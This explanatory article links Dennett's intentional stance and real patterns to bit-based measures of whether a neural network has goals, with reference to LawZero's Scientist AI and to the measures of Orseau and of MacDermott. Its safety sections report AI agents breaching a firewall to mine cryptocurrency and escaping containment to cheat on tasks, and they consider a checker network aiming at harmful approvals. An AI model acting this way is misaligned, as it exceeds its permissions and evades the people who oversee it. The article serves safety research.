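# Saying a neural network has no goals because goals do not help predict it

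## What are the intentional stance and real patterns?

The intentional stance is a method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what such an agent ought to believe and want, and expecting the system to do whatever would serve those wants. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set the method out in 1971 and later built a theory of mind on it, according to which a system has beliefs and goals if the method predicts its behaviour reliably. The theory applies to people, animals and machines, so it also gives a reason to deny that a particular machine has goals if supposing that it wants something never helps anyone predict it.

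A neural network, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. An input such as a sentence or an image enters at the first layer, each layer transforms what it receives, and the last layer produces an output. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by running the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. The result is a long list of numbers, and anyone who has the list can copy the network, run it on any input and read the output. Some developers publish their weights for download, while others keep them private and let customers send inputs over the internet. Even when researchers have all the weights, they still understand little about how large networks produce their outputs.

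### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move.

One could adopt the physical stance, which means finding out the machine's exact physical state and applying the laws of nature to predict what it will do. For the chess computer, this would mean following the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but it would take too long to finish. In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a flooded computer will not respond.

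The design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. An opponent who had the chess program could work through its instructions to predict its move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. The prediction holds only while the clock works as designed. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, only the physical stance could predict what it would do.

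By 1971 the best chess programs had grown too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. Their opponents could still use the intentional stance, which meant asking what the best move would be, given the aims of chess, the rules and the information the machine had. In the 1981 version, the predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. The predictor then expects it to act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Someone using this method can say that the computer will not take a knight because it knows that doing so would lead to the loss of a rook, and it does not want that.

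This prediction requires no knowledge of the program, but it rests on a stronger assumption than the design stance does, namely that the machine is well designed as well as working as designed. If the program has a blind spot, the prediction fails there. The method also doesn't usually identify a single move. A player typically has many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen worth considering, so the intentional stance narrows the options but often leaves the final choice open. Dennett finds the same with people. Nobody can predict a politician's exact words in a speech, but it may be quite safe to bet on which side the politician will take.

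An intentional system is one whose behaviour this method predicts well. Dennett's 1971 definition required only that ascribing beliefs and desires explain and predict the behaviour at least sometimes, and left open whether the system "really" had them. By 1981 he required behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and claimed that there is nothing more to being a true believer. The predictions must genuinely succeed. Anything whose behaviour a horoscope predicts could likewise be called an "astrological system", but no such system is known.

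The two papers also differ in emphasis in a way that matters for claims about what a machine lacks. In 1971 Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This seems to suggest that a thing could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, a reading Dennett discouraged ten years later. He argued that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact, and would remain one even if super-intelligent Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone.

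### The lectern and the thermostat

The definition may be so broad that it excludes nothing. Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, which he says will not relax their grip until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and to apple trees, which he describes as cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also reports an electrician's advice that lightning always wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking second best.

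Dennett's test case was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all else to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. The prediction will remain correct for as long as anyone watches, so judged by accuracy alone, the lectern is an ideal intentional system.

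Dennett answers that the lectern does not qualify because treating it as a believer gives people no predictive power they did not already have. Everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and the belief and desire were tailored in an unprincipled way to fit that knowledge. If the lectern had been on castors on a sloping floor, the same approach would have given it a desire to reach the far wall. The explanation also does badly when circumstances change. If two porters carry the lectern into the corridor, it does not try to return to what it supposedly believes is the centre of the civilised world, and someone has to invent a new belief to explain why. The ordinary knowledge that heavy furniture stays where people leave it covers both cases without revision.

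The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed a similar rule in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). One of his conditions for a good assignment of beliefs to a machine is that, when two assignments account for the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is preferable. Under this rule, a stone that neither changes nor does anything has no beliefs, because none are needed to account for it.

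The thermostat is a borderline case. McCarthy describes one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. Unlike the lectern, the thermostat acts differently in different circumstances, and we can predict how from its goal. But McCarthy concedes that the beliefs are unnecessary for studying thermostats, since people can understand how the device works without them. The rule "on below this temperature, off above that one" is as short as the description in terms of beliefs and a goal, and gives the same predictions. Dennett calls the intentional reading a handy crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude, which engineers can do without.

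Still, ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is more useful than ascribing them to a lectern in one respect. Thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, and McCarthy points out that the ascribed beliefs vary less from one thermostat to another than the mechanisms do. A person who knows only that the box on the wall is there to keep the room at 20 degrees can predict its behaviour without opening it. The prediction is the same whether one calls that a goal or a rule about temperature.

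A simple thermostat believes very little. Connected to other inputs and outputs, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. Dennett imagines adding to it step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel and buys from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the same machinery could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes more apt to say that it has beliefs about this room and its temperature. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the series at which real representation begins. If he is right, having goals comes in degrees, and a flat yes or no about whether a simple system has them may be stronger than the facts support.

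### Bar codes and bits

Someone could accept all this and still regard beliefs and desires as useful fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies by asking when any pattern is real, and starts with one that has nothing to do with minds.

Dennett describes six black-and-white pictures, which he calls frames, all printed by the same computer program. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, to make five black bars. The program also added random noise, in amounts that varied between frames. In frame D the bars are almost perfect. In frame F the noise has destroyed them, and the frame looks no different from random dots.

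Suppose someone has to send a frame to another person exactly as it is. The surest way is to list each dot as black or white, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits in total. This list, called the bit map, works for any picture, including pure noise. Frame D has a shorter description: ten rows of ninety dots, repeating ten black then ten white, plus the numbers of the few dots that break this pattern.

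Some arithmetic shows how the saving shrinks. Ten bits are enough to point to any one of 900 dots. If the noise flips one dot in a hundred, the nine exceptions cost 90 bits, and even after adding the rule itself the message is far shorter than the bit map. If it flips a quarter of the dots, there are 225 exceptions, and at ten bits each they cost 2,250 bits, much worse than sending the whole picture. A better code rescues the pattern, though. When each dot flips independently with probability *p*, the most efficient way of recording the flips takes on average about

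900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

For *p* = 1/4 that comes to roughly 730 bits, still fewer than the bit map needs. For *p* = 1/2 it comes to 900, the same as the bit map, so the sentence about bars only adds length. Frame F is such a case, and describing it as bars with exceptions takes, on average, slightly more bits than the bit map.

Dennett builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that has no description appreciably shorter than the series itself. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it". So a pattern can be real even if nobody notices it. If someone rewrote the dots of frame B as hexadecimal (base-16) digits, a human reader would see no trace of the bars, though the data would be the same. A creature with different senses might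 see them at once.

Giving each frame a name and sending only the name, such as "F", doesn't save bits overall. Dennett explains in a footnote that a naming system has to be able to name every possible frame of 900 dots, so the names themselves run to 900 bits. A label can be shorter only if the sender and receiver have already stored the frame it stands for, and the total should include what they stored.

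Often people do not want an exact copy. They may settle for "bars, with 25% noise" and get some dots wrong rather than list every exception. How much error to accept for a shorter description depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much work the calculation takes. Two people betting on the same dots may both make money using different patterns.

When the analogy is applied to behaviour, the bit map becomes the full record of everything a system does, the rule about bars becomes a statement of its beliefs and desires, and the exceptions become its lapses. The lectern's behaviour certainly contains a real pattern, because it is extremely compressible: "it stays put" replaces any list of positions, however long. But adding the lectern's supposed desire only makes the description longer. A system has goals in Dennett's sense only if attributing goals to it helps shorten the description.

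A pattern in behaviour also need not have a copy inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett disagrees, and illustrates this with a second set of pictures. These began as blurry clusters of dots. A simple procedure repeatedly picked a small window at random and turned every dot in it to the colour of the majority, until sharp-edged bars emerged that look much like the first set. The procedure had no rule about ten black dots and ten white ones. By the same reasoning, failing to find anything like a stored goal in a network's weights would not, on its own, show that goals fail to predict what the network does.

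### A chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett uses the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970, to get from dots on a page to minds. It has no players and runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time advances in ticks, and the state of a cell at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, the cell will be on; otherwise it will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the Game of Life, so anyone who takes the physical stance and applies the rule patiently can predict the future of any arrangement of cells with perfect accuracy.

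The grid can also be described in terms of objects larger than single cells. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears every four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. People who know these objects can predict what a large arrangement will do without computing every cell, though stray debris can make the prediction wrong. They can also build with them. Mathematicians showed that gliders and eaters could in principle make up a universal Turing machine, a computer able to run any program, and someone has since built one. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes a Turing machine completed in 2000, and Rendell, in *A Fully Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, extended it with a tape that grows without limit.

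A computer that can run any program can play chess, and Dennett imagines one in the Life world playing against itself. He bases its size on the writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre square, the screen would have to be three kilometres across, and from far enough away to see all of it, the machine would look like a hazy glow.

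The glow would mean nothing to someone who didn't know what it was, though the rule would still predict every cell. Someone who guessed that it was a computer could follow its symbols and internal states instead of its gliders. If they also guessed that it was playing chess, and worked out which configurations stood for which moves, they could look for White's best move and predict the stream of gliders that would encode it. Dennett estimates that this replaces computing a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks with a little chess thinking that a person can do in their head. The shortcut can fail where the cell-by-cell calculation cannot, because the program may play badly or debris may drift in and break the machine before the game is over. When the two methods disagree, the physical prediction is correct, but it usually requires more computation than anyone can carry out.

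## What does it mean to say that a network has no goals because goals do not help predict it?

People trying to build a network without goals have the most reason to say that a network has none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called the Scientist AI, which would answer questions about the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that explain the available data. The other, a neural network, estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is now developing the system. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns a probability of 0.05.

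The motive is safety. Developers usually train a language model to continue human writing, then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio and his co-authors worry that a network picks up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating people, and that it learns from rewards to steer what happens next. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term implicit agency for models that act as though they have goals nobody designed into them. As an example, it cites a report by Alibaba researchers that one of their AI agents had opened a way through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described newer incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks.

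### What the Scientist AI is supposed to lack

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a highly intelligent system that is "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". The paper divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of actions open to a system. By its definition and that of the 2025 proposal, a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, is not goal-directed if its training only favours giving a high probability to the correct class. It does have a preference if the trainers give one class double weight.

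The 2025 proposal adds that having a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it, and the Scientist AI's network is meant to start fresh with each question. LawZero also says that the network does not "care" about the effects of its answers. By its definition, a system cares about consequences if they influence its outputs in any way.

Most of the case for these absences rests on how the network would be trained. It starts with random weights, and Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a persistent goal takes many coordinated choices, which are unlikely to arise by chance. Training then provides no signal about the effects of the network's answers on the world, which they call consequence invariance. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove an upper bound on the probability that such training produces a dangerous network.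 The bound is low only if dangerous networks are rare among those that fit the data equally well and training does not happen to favour them. They argue for both conditions but have not established them for specific scenarios. They also accept that something in the weights might steer safety-critical answers while giving coherent explanations for them.

The training argument gives a reason to expect a network without goals, but someone examining the finished network still needs to know what would count as finding a goal. The same paper suggests that intention has a statistical signature, which is that a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. This is close to Dennett's criterion, since someone could have predicted the outcome by knowing the system's aim but not by assuming it had none.

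### Two ways for a goal to be useless

Under Dennett's criterion, saying that a network has no goals means that none of the goals under consideration, if attributed to the network, helps predict what it does. If "it wants to win" does not help predict what a chess network does, that rules out only the goal of winning. The network may still have another goal, such as losing, if its developers trained it to lose.

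A goal can be useless for predicting a network because predictions based on it are no better than chance. If a network with random weights is given a chess position where six of the thirty legal moves are any good, it will choose one of the six about a fifth of the time, as often as someone picking moves at random. Assuming that the network wants to win doesn't help us predict its next move.

Attributing a goal to a system can also be useless even when it predicts the system's behavior very well, because a mechanistic description may predict it just as well. Dennett's lectern is one example, and a spam filter that blocks every message containing the word "lottery" is another. If we said that the filter wants to protect people from fraud, we would correctly predict what it does with many messages, but the rule about the word is short and correctly predicts what it does with all of them.

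Suppose the classifier with the doubled class sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased, and its trainers counted the diseased ones double. If the probability of disease given the evidence is *p*, an ideal classifier trained this way reports 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so it reports 67% when the probability is 50%. This classifier has a preference by Bengio and colleagues' definition. But we can calculate every output exactly from the evidence and the formula, so assuming that the classifier would rather find disease doesn't improve any prediction, and by the predictive test it has no goal. The two definitions give different answers here, so anyone who says that a network has no goals needs to say which one they are using.

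It also matters why goals do not help. Anyone who expects the network to pursue a goal will be wrong if goals predict its behaviour no better than chance, but right if the goal is unnecessary only because a mechanistic description predicts equally well. For example, "steer towards the hottest object ahead" may predict a missile's path as well as "it wants to hit the aircraft", but the pilot is in the same danger whichever description we use. A developer who wants to reassure people about what a network will do therefore has to show that goals predict its behaviour badly, not just that a goal-free description predicts it equally well.

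### The claim in bits

To compare a goal with a mechanistic description, we need to measure how long each description is and how badly it predicts, and we can measure both in bits. If a description gave probability *p* to the output that occurs, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. For example, if a forecast gives rain a probability of 0.05, the surprise is 4.3 bits if it rains and 0.07 bits if it stays dry. The surprise is zero if the description was certain of the output and infinite if it had ruled the output out, so a sensible description leaves some probability for its own mistakes.

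Take *n* inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ* and the outputs *y*₁ to *yₙ* that the network gave. The total cost of a description *m* is

length of *m* in bits + Σ −log₂ *m*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*),

where *m*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) is the probability that the description gave to the actual output, and the sum runs over all *n* cases.

Now find the cheapest mechanistic description and the cheapest goal-based one, considering only those that give their predictions within a fixed limit on computation. The predictive gain is

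lowest mechanistic total − lowest goal-based total.

The no-goals claim is that this gain is no larger than a stated margin.

A description counts as goal-based if it names an outcome and we use it to predict outputs by working out what would bring that outcome about. It may also include mechanistic parts, because the test is whether a goal adds anything to them. Without a rule like this, two people could do the same calculation and reach opposite verdicts because one classified "it searches for the move that leads to checkmate" as a mechanism and the other classified it as a goal. Mechanistic descriptions range from "every legal move is equally likely" to a complete copy of the weights, which may predict every output perfectly but can be billions of bits long.

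Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to weigh theories about the world in a way much like adding length to surprise. They multiply the probability that a theory gives to the data by a prior probability that falls exponentially with the theory's length in bits. If the prior halves with each extra bit, the theory with the smallest sum of length and surprise is the most probable. Each bit of advantage over another theory doubles the odds in its favour, so a ten-bit advantage makes the odds about a thousand to one.

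The proposal also gives a reason for limiting the reasoner's computing power. Quantum physics covers chemistry in principle, but nobody can carry out the calculations for large molecules, so a reasoner with finite computing power will often do better with approximate chemical theories. Similarly, the best usable description of a network may be one that gives it a goal, even though a more exact description exists.

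The statistical signature of intention can also be measured in bits. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Scientist AI's network checking a mental-health chatbot's replies before users see them. To cause severe harm on a large scale, the network would have to pass many harmful replies as safe, say 100 for each of 100 users. If one candidate network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer the figures only to give a sense of scale. Seeing all 10,000 errors would give about 66,000 bits of surprise to someone who expected independent errors at that rate, but almost none to someone who supposed that the network was aiming at the harm.

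However, that comparison uses unaimed errors as the baseline. A broken checker that approves everything would make the same 10,000 mistakes, and "it approves everything" is at least as short as a description of any goal. To tell a broken checker from one with a goal, we would have to see whether it still blocks bad replies that do not serve the harm.

### A chess network

The numbers in this example are made up, apart from Dennett's half a dozen moves worth considering.

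Suppose a network playing chess has 30 legal moves in each position. If we know only the rules and treat every legal move as equally likely, the surprise at each move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If we also suppose that the network wants to win, and this leaves six equally likely moves, the surprise is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Supposing the goal therefore reduces the surprise by log₂(30/6), or about 2.3 bits a move.

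The goal only has to be stated once. If it takes 200 bits to state the goal and how to recognise the moves that serve it, a description of the network's moves that uses the goal becomes shorter than one that doesn't after 87 moves, a little over two games if the network makes 40 moves in each. After 1,000 moves it is about 2,100 bits shorter.

This works even if the network plays imperfectly. If it picks one of the six good moves 90% of the time and one of the other 24 the rest of the time, a description that allows for these lapses still saves about 1.65 bits a move. It saves nothing if the network picks a good move only 20% of the time, because choosing moves at random would give the same rate.

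Now suppose someone studies the network's games and finds a 500-bit rule about its habits, which mentions no goals and leaves only three moves in each position. The totals after 1,000 moves are:

| Description | Length in bits | Surprise in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every legal move is equally likely | 0 | 4,907 | 4,907 |
| It wants to win, which leaves six moves | 200 | 2,585 | 2,785 |
| The rule about habits, which leaves three | 500 | 1,585 | 2,085 |
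| The rule and the goal together, still leaving three | 700 | 1,585 | 2,285 |
| The rule and the goal together, leaving two | 700 | 1,000 | 1,700 |

Before anyone finds the rule, the goal has a predictive gain of about 2,100 bits. Once the rule is available, the result depends on whether the goal narrows the choice of moves any further. If the same three moves remain, adding the goal uses 200 bits and saves none, so the network has no goals by this test, even though "it wants to win" predicts far better than chance. If the goal cuts the three moves to two, adding it uses 200 bits but saves 585, so the network has a goal.

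### Five choices behind the verdict

The chess example gives a definite answer because it fixes the predictor, the baseline, the input distribution, the goals considered and the margin. Published measures of goal-directedness differ in these choices, and changing any one can change the answer.

Describing the goal takes only 200 bits if the predictor already knows how to judge a chess move. If the description also had to include a 100-kilobyte chess program, which is 800,000 bits, it would take about 345,000 moves for the goal to save as many bits as its description uses. A beginner who could tell only that half the moves were bad would save one bit a move, less than half of what the better player saves.

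When the baseline for judging whether goals help is a mechanistic description of the network, improving that description makes a no-goals claim easier to make but less informative. If goals predict the network's moves no better than assuming every move is equally likely, its play shows no sign of goals, but if they only fail to improve on an excellent rule, the network could still beat everyone it plays.

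A network can behave like an agent on some inputs and not on others. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed "relative to its training corpus". They add that the same model often acts like an agent when someone gives it a context that sets a goal, since it is imitating people and people have goals. Anyone who claims that a network has no goals therefore has to specify which inputs the claim covers and how often each occurs. They should also give the number of cases, because assuming a goal may not improve predictions enough to justify the added complexity after 50 moves, but may do so after 500.

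If the list of goals is too short, the test may miss the right one, as it would if nobody considered that the chess network might want to lose. An unlimited list would always include a desire that fits, such as the desire to make exactly the moves the network made, but stating that desire means listing the moves, which takes about as many bits as it saves. Dennett has an informal version of this safeguard. He requires a special story for any bizarre desire, and the story makes the description longer.

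We need a margin because some goal may fit a short record by luck. Suppose the network chooses at random among its legal moves. Then the chance that any goal gives a description at least ten bits shorter than the equal-odds description, counting the bits needed to state the goal, is less than one in a thousand. This holds however many goals we try, as long as no description in our code is the beginning of another. Picking one goal out of a long list takes more bits than picking one out of a short list, which offsets the extra chances of a lucky fit.

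### How much is none?

The predictive gain is a number, so "this network has no goals" means that the gain is below a chosen threshold. Bengio and colleagues also say that agency comes in degrees, which is why they restrict the Scientist AI's possible actions as well as trying to remove its goals.

The threshold for how much a goal must help prediction can apply to the total gain or to the gain per case. The total measures how strong the evidence is that a goal helps at all, while the gain per case measures how much it helps. A goal that saves 0.01 bits per move will save 10,000 bits over a million moves, minus the bits needed to state the goal. The evidence for the tendency is then overwhelming, even though the tendency is too slight for anyone to notice in a single game against the network. If the threshold is a fixed total, any persistent tendency will eventually exceed it, and the no-goals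 claim will fail for almost every network that anyone watches for long enough. A threshold per case avoids this, but someone has to decide how slight a tendency must be to ignore it.

Whether 0.01 bits matters depends on what the network is for. When a network chooses between two options, 0.01 bits is roughly the difference between picking the option that serves a goal 50% of the time and picking it 56% of the time. This hardly matters in a game of chess, but in a network that decides which of a chatbot's doubtful replies to let through, it could mean 600 more harmful approvals in every 10,000 decisions.

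## How can the predictive value of a goal be measured?

The chess example used made-up numbers. To calculate a predictive gain from recorded behaviour, researchers have to write out the mechanistic and goal-based descriptions precisely enough for a computer to score them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) did this for a small shape moving around a maze. Most later work uses the easier test of whether a goal predicts behaviour better than random guessing.

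### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues consider a system that receives an input at each step and returns an output. They treat the system as a device when they predict its next output with a rule that maps the inputs and outputs so far directly to probabilities. They treat it as an agent when they name a utility function and work out which outputs would score highest. One can describe any system either way, so the question is which description predicts it better.

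They start with informal cases. Someone who supposes that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws give the parabola directly. For a thermostat, the goal-based and mechanical descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

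Orseau and colleagues average over many devices and goals, because it would be unfair to base the comparison on the one device and one goal that somebody happened to think of. They give each device in a chosen set a starting weight, with the weights adding up to one, and predict each output with the weighted average of the devices' probabilities. After each output, they multiply each device's weight by the probability it gave to that output and rescale, so devices that predict well gain weight. In the ideal version, a device whose description takes *ℓ* bits starts with a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*). The total surprise of the average is then at most *ℓ* bits more than that of using the device alone from the start, and *ℓ* is also what the formula for predictive gain adds for length.

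They build a similar average for agents, over utility functions. Anyone who assumed perfect rationality would be infinitely surprised by an agent's first mistake. They therefore assume that an agent picks one of the best outputs with probability 1 − ε and some other output with probability ε, and they average over every error rate from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four possible moves, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the system makes the best move on *k* of *T* steps. For one goal, the probability of the record comes to

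(1/3)^(*T* − *k*) / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*)],

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* steps were the correct ones. For ten perfect moves this is 1/11. If four goals were equally likely at the start, the right one contributes a quarter of that, or 1/44.

Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they measure surprise in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A probability of 1/44 is a surprise of 3.8 nats. One mistake in the ten moves would raise the surprise to 7.2 nats. Treating the four possible moves at each step as equally likely would give 13.9 nats, so supposing the goal still improves the prediction after one mistake.

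The last step is Bayes' rule. If *A* is the probability that the agent average gives to the whole record, *D* is the probability that the device average gives to it, and the two start at even odds, then

probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The predictive gain is the total surprise under the device model minus the total surprise under the agent model. Each nat of gain multiplies the odds that the system is an agent by about 2.7.

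### Balloons in a maze

In the experiments, a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose its moves, so the results test the method but are not evidence about any trained network.

The agent average covers four goals, one for each balloon. The device average covers rules that depend only on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead (a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons). That makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. The program learns the rule as it goes along. The first time a situation comes up, the program gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move there every time, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7.

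These are the total surprises in nats, where lower is better:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed balloons on the way, with agents limited to one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
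| The same run, with agents that can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The device description predicts circling well because the same few situations recur. If there are four situations and each occurs about six times, the learning rule gives a total of about 18 nats. Random guessing would give 34.7 nats over 25 steps, and assuming that the triangle wanted a balloon predicted its circling even less well than that. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, assuming a goal lowered the total by 6.9 nats, which makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

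On the roundabout trip to the blue balloon, random guessing would give a log loss of 91.5 nats. Using the goal to predict the route lowers the loss by 19.5 nats compared with guessing, but by only 11.5 nats compared with the device average, because a rule about walls and last moves already predicts part of the route.

The random run shows a weakness in forcing a choice between two descriptions. Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but only because the device average predicted the patternless moves slightly less badly than the other average. Treating all four moves as equally likely predicts them better than either average, with a loss of 138.6 nats.

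In the wall-following run, the 45.6 nats show only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that this seems less like agency once someone has the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That is plausible, but the 45.6 nats are not evidence for it.

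In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon and turns towards another before it arrives. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, half the journey looks like a series of mistakes, and the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The surprise under the agent hypothesis fell from 92.1 nats to 30.3, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The triangle's moves and the device average were the same in both calculations. Someone who had stopped after the first would have been extremely confident that the triangle had no goals, only because the list of agents left out those that can change goals.

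A richer set of devices could reverse a verdict in the same way. These devices see one cell and remember one move, while the agent average uses a map of the whole maze and a computer's solution of the best route to each balloon. Neither the map nor the planning adds anything to the agent's total. Orseau and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with a version of their method that penalises devices for slow computation. If planning is free for agents, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting each bit of a utility function's description twice. (With unlimited computation and no penalty for slowness, the problem runs the other way, since a device description can contain a program that does the agent's planning.)

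A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) check whether a system's internal workings are consistent with holding beliefs about the hidden facts in such a model and acting on them optimally. This is a stricter test of the inside of a system than comparing predictions, which they don't do. But consistency alone does not show that a goal is useful, since a lectern's behaviour is also consistent with a wish to stay where it is.

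### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but leaves out the devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability, the mouse sees which, and it goes one way or the other. To find out how well "it wants the cheese" predicts the mouse, we need to know what that goal leads us to expect from a mouse that isn't perfect. For each level of success that a mouse could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, because anything less random would assume something more than the goal. With a single decision, this policy gives option *d* in situation *s* a probability proportional to

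exp(β × expected utility of *d* in *s*).

The number β says how strongly the utility governs the choice. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. If *q* is the probability that this policy gives to the choice the system made, and *n* is the number of options, then

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [ln *q* − ln(1/*n*)],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions.

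Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts the same 80%. The average of ln *q* is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln(1/2), or −0.69, for a random guess. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If β were always 1, we would predict that the mouse gets the cheese 88% of the time when getting it is worth 1 and not getting it is worth −1, but 98% of the time when the values are 2 and −2, although the mouse's preference is the same in both cases. When β is fitted to the behaviour, doubling the utilities halves β and does not change the score.

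MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions. Random choice scores zero. A system that always takes the best option gets the maximum score, if there is only one best option, and so does a system that always takes the worst. A mouse that reliably runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because β can be negative and reliably missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a minus sign.

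They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes whether it gets cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random of them is pure chance, so the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. They accept that MEG gives zero there, but point out that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so it doesn't separate a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. That seems right, so a score of zero is evidence against a goal only if the system had some way of bringing the goal about.

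Researchers can also use MEG to search for a goal without proposing one first. They specify a family of utility functions, such as all those a small neural network can represent, and a program adjusts the function and β together to predict the behaviour as well as possible.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind sometimes blows it one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

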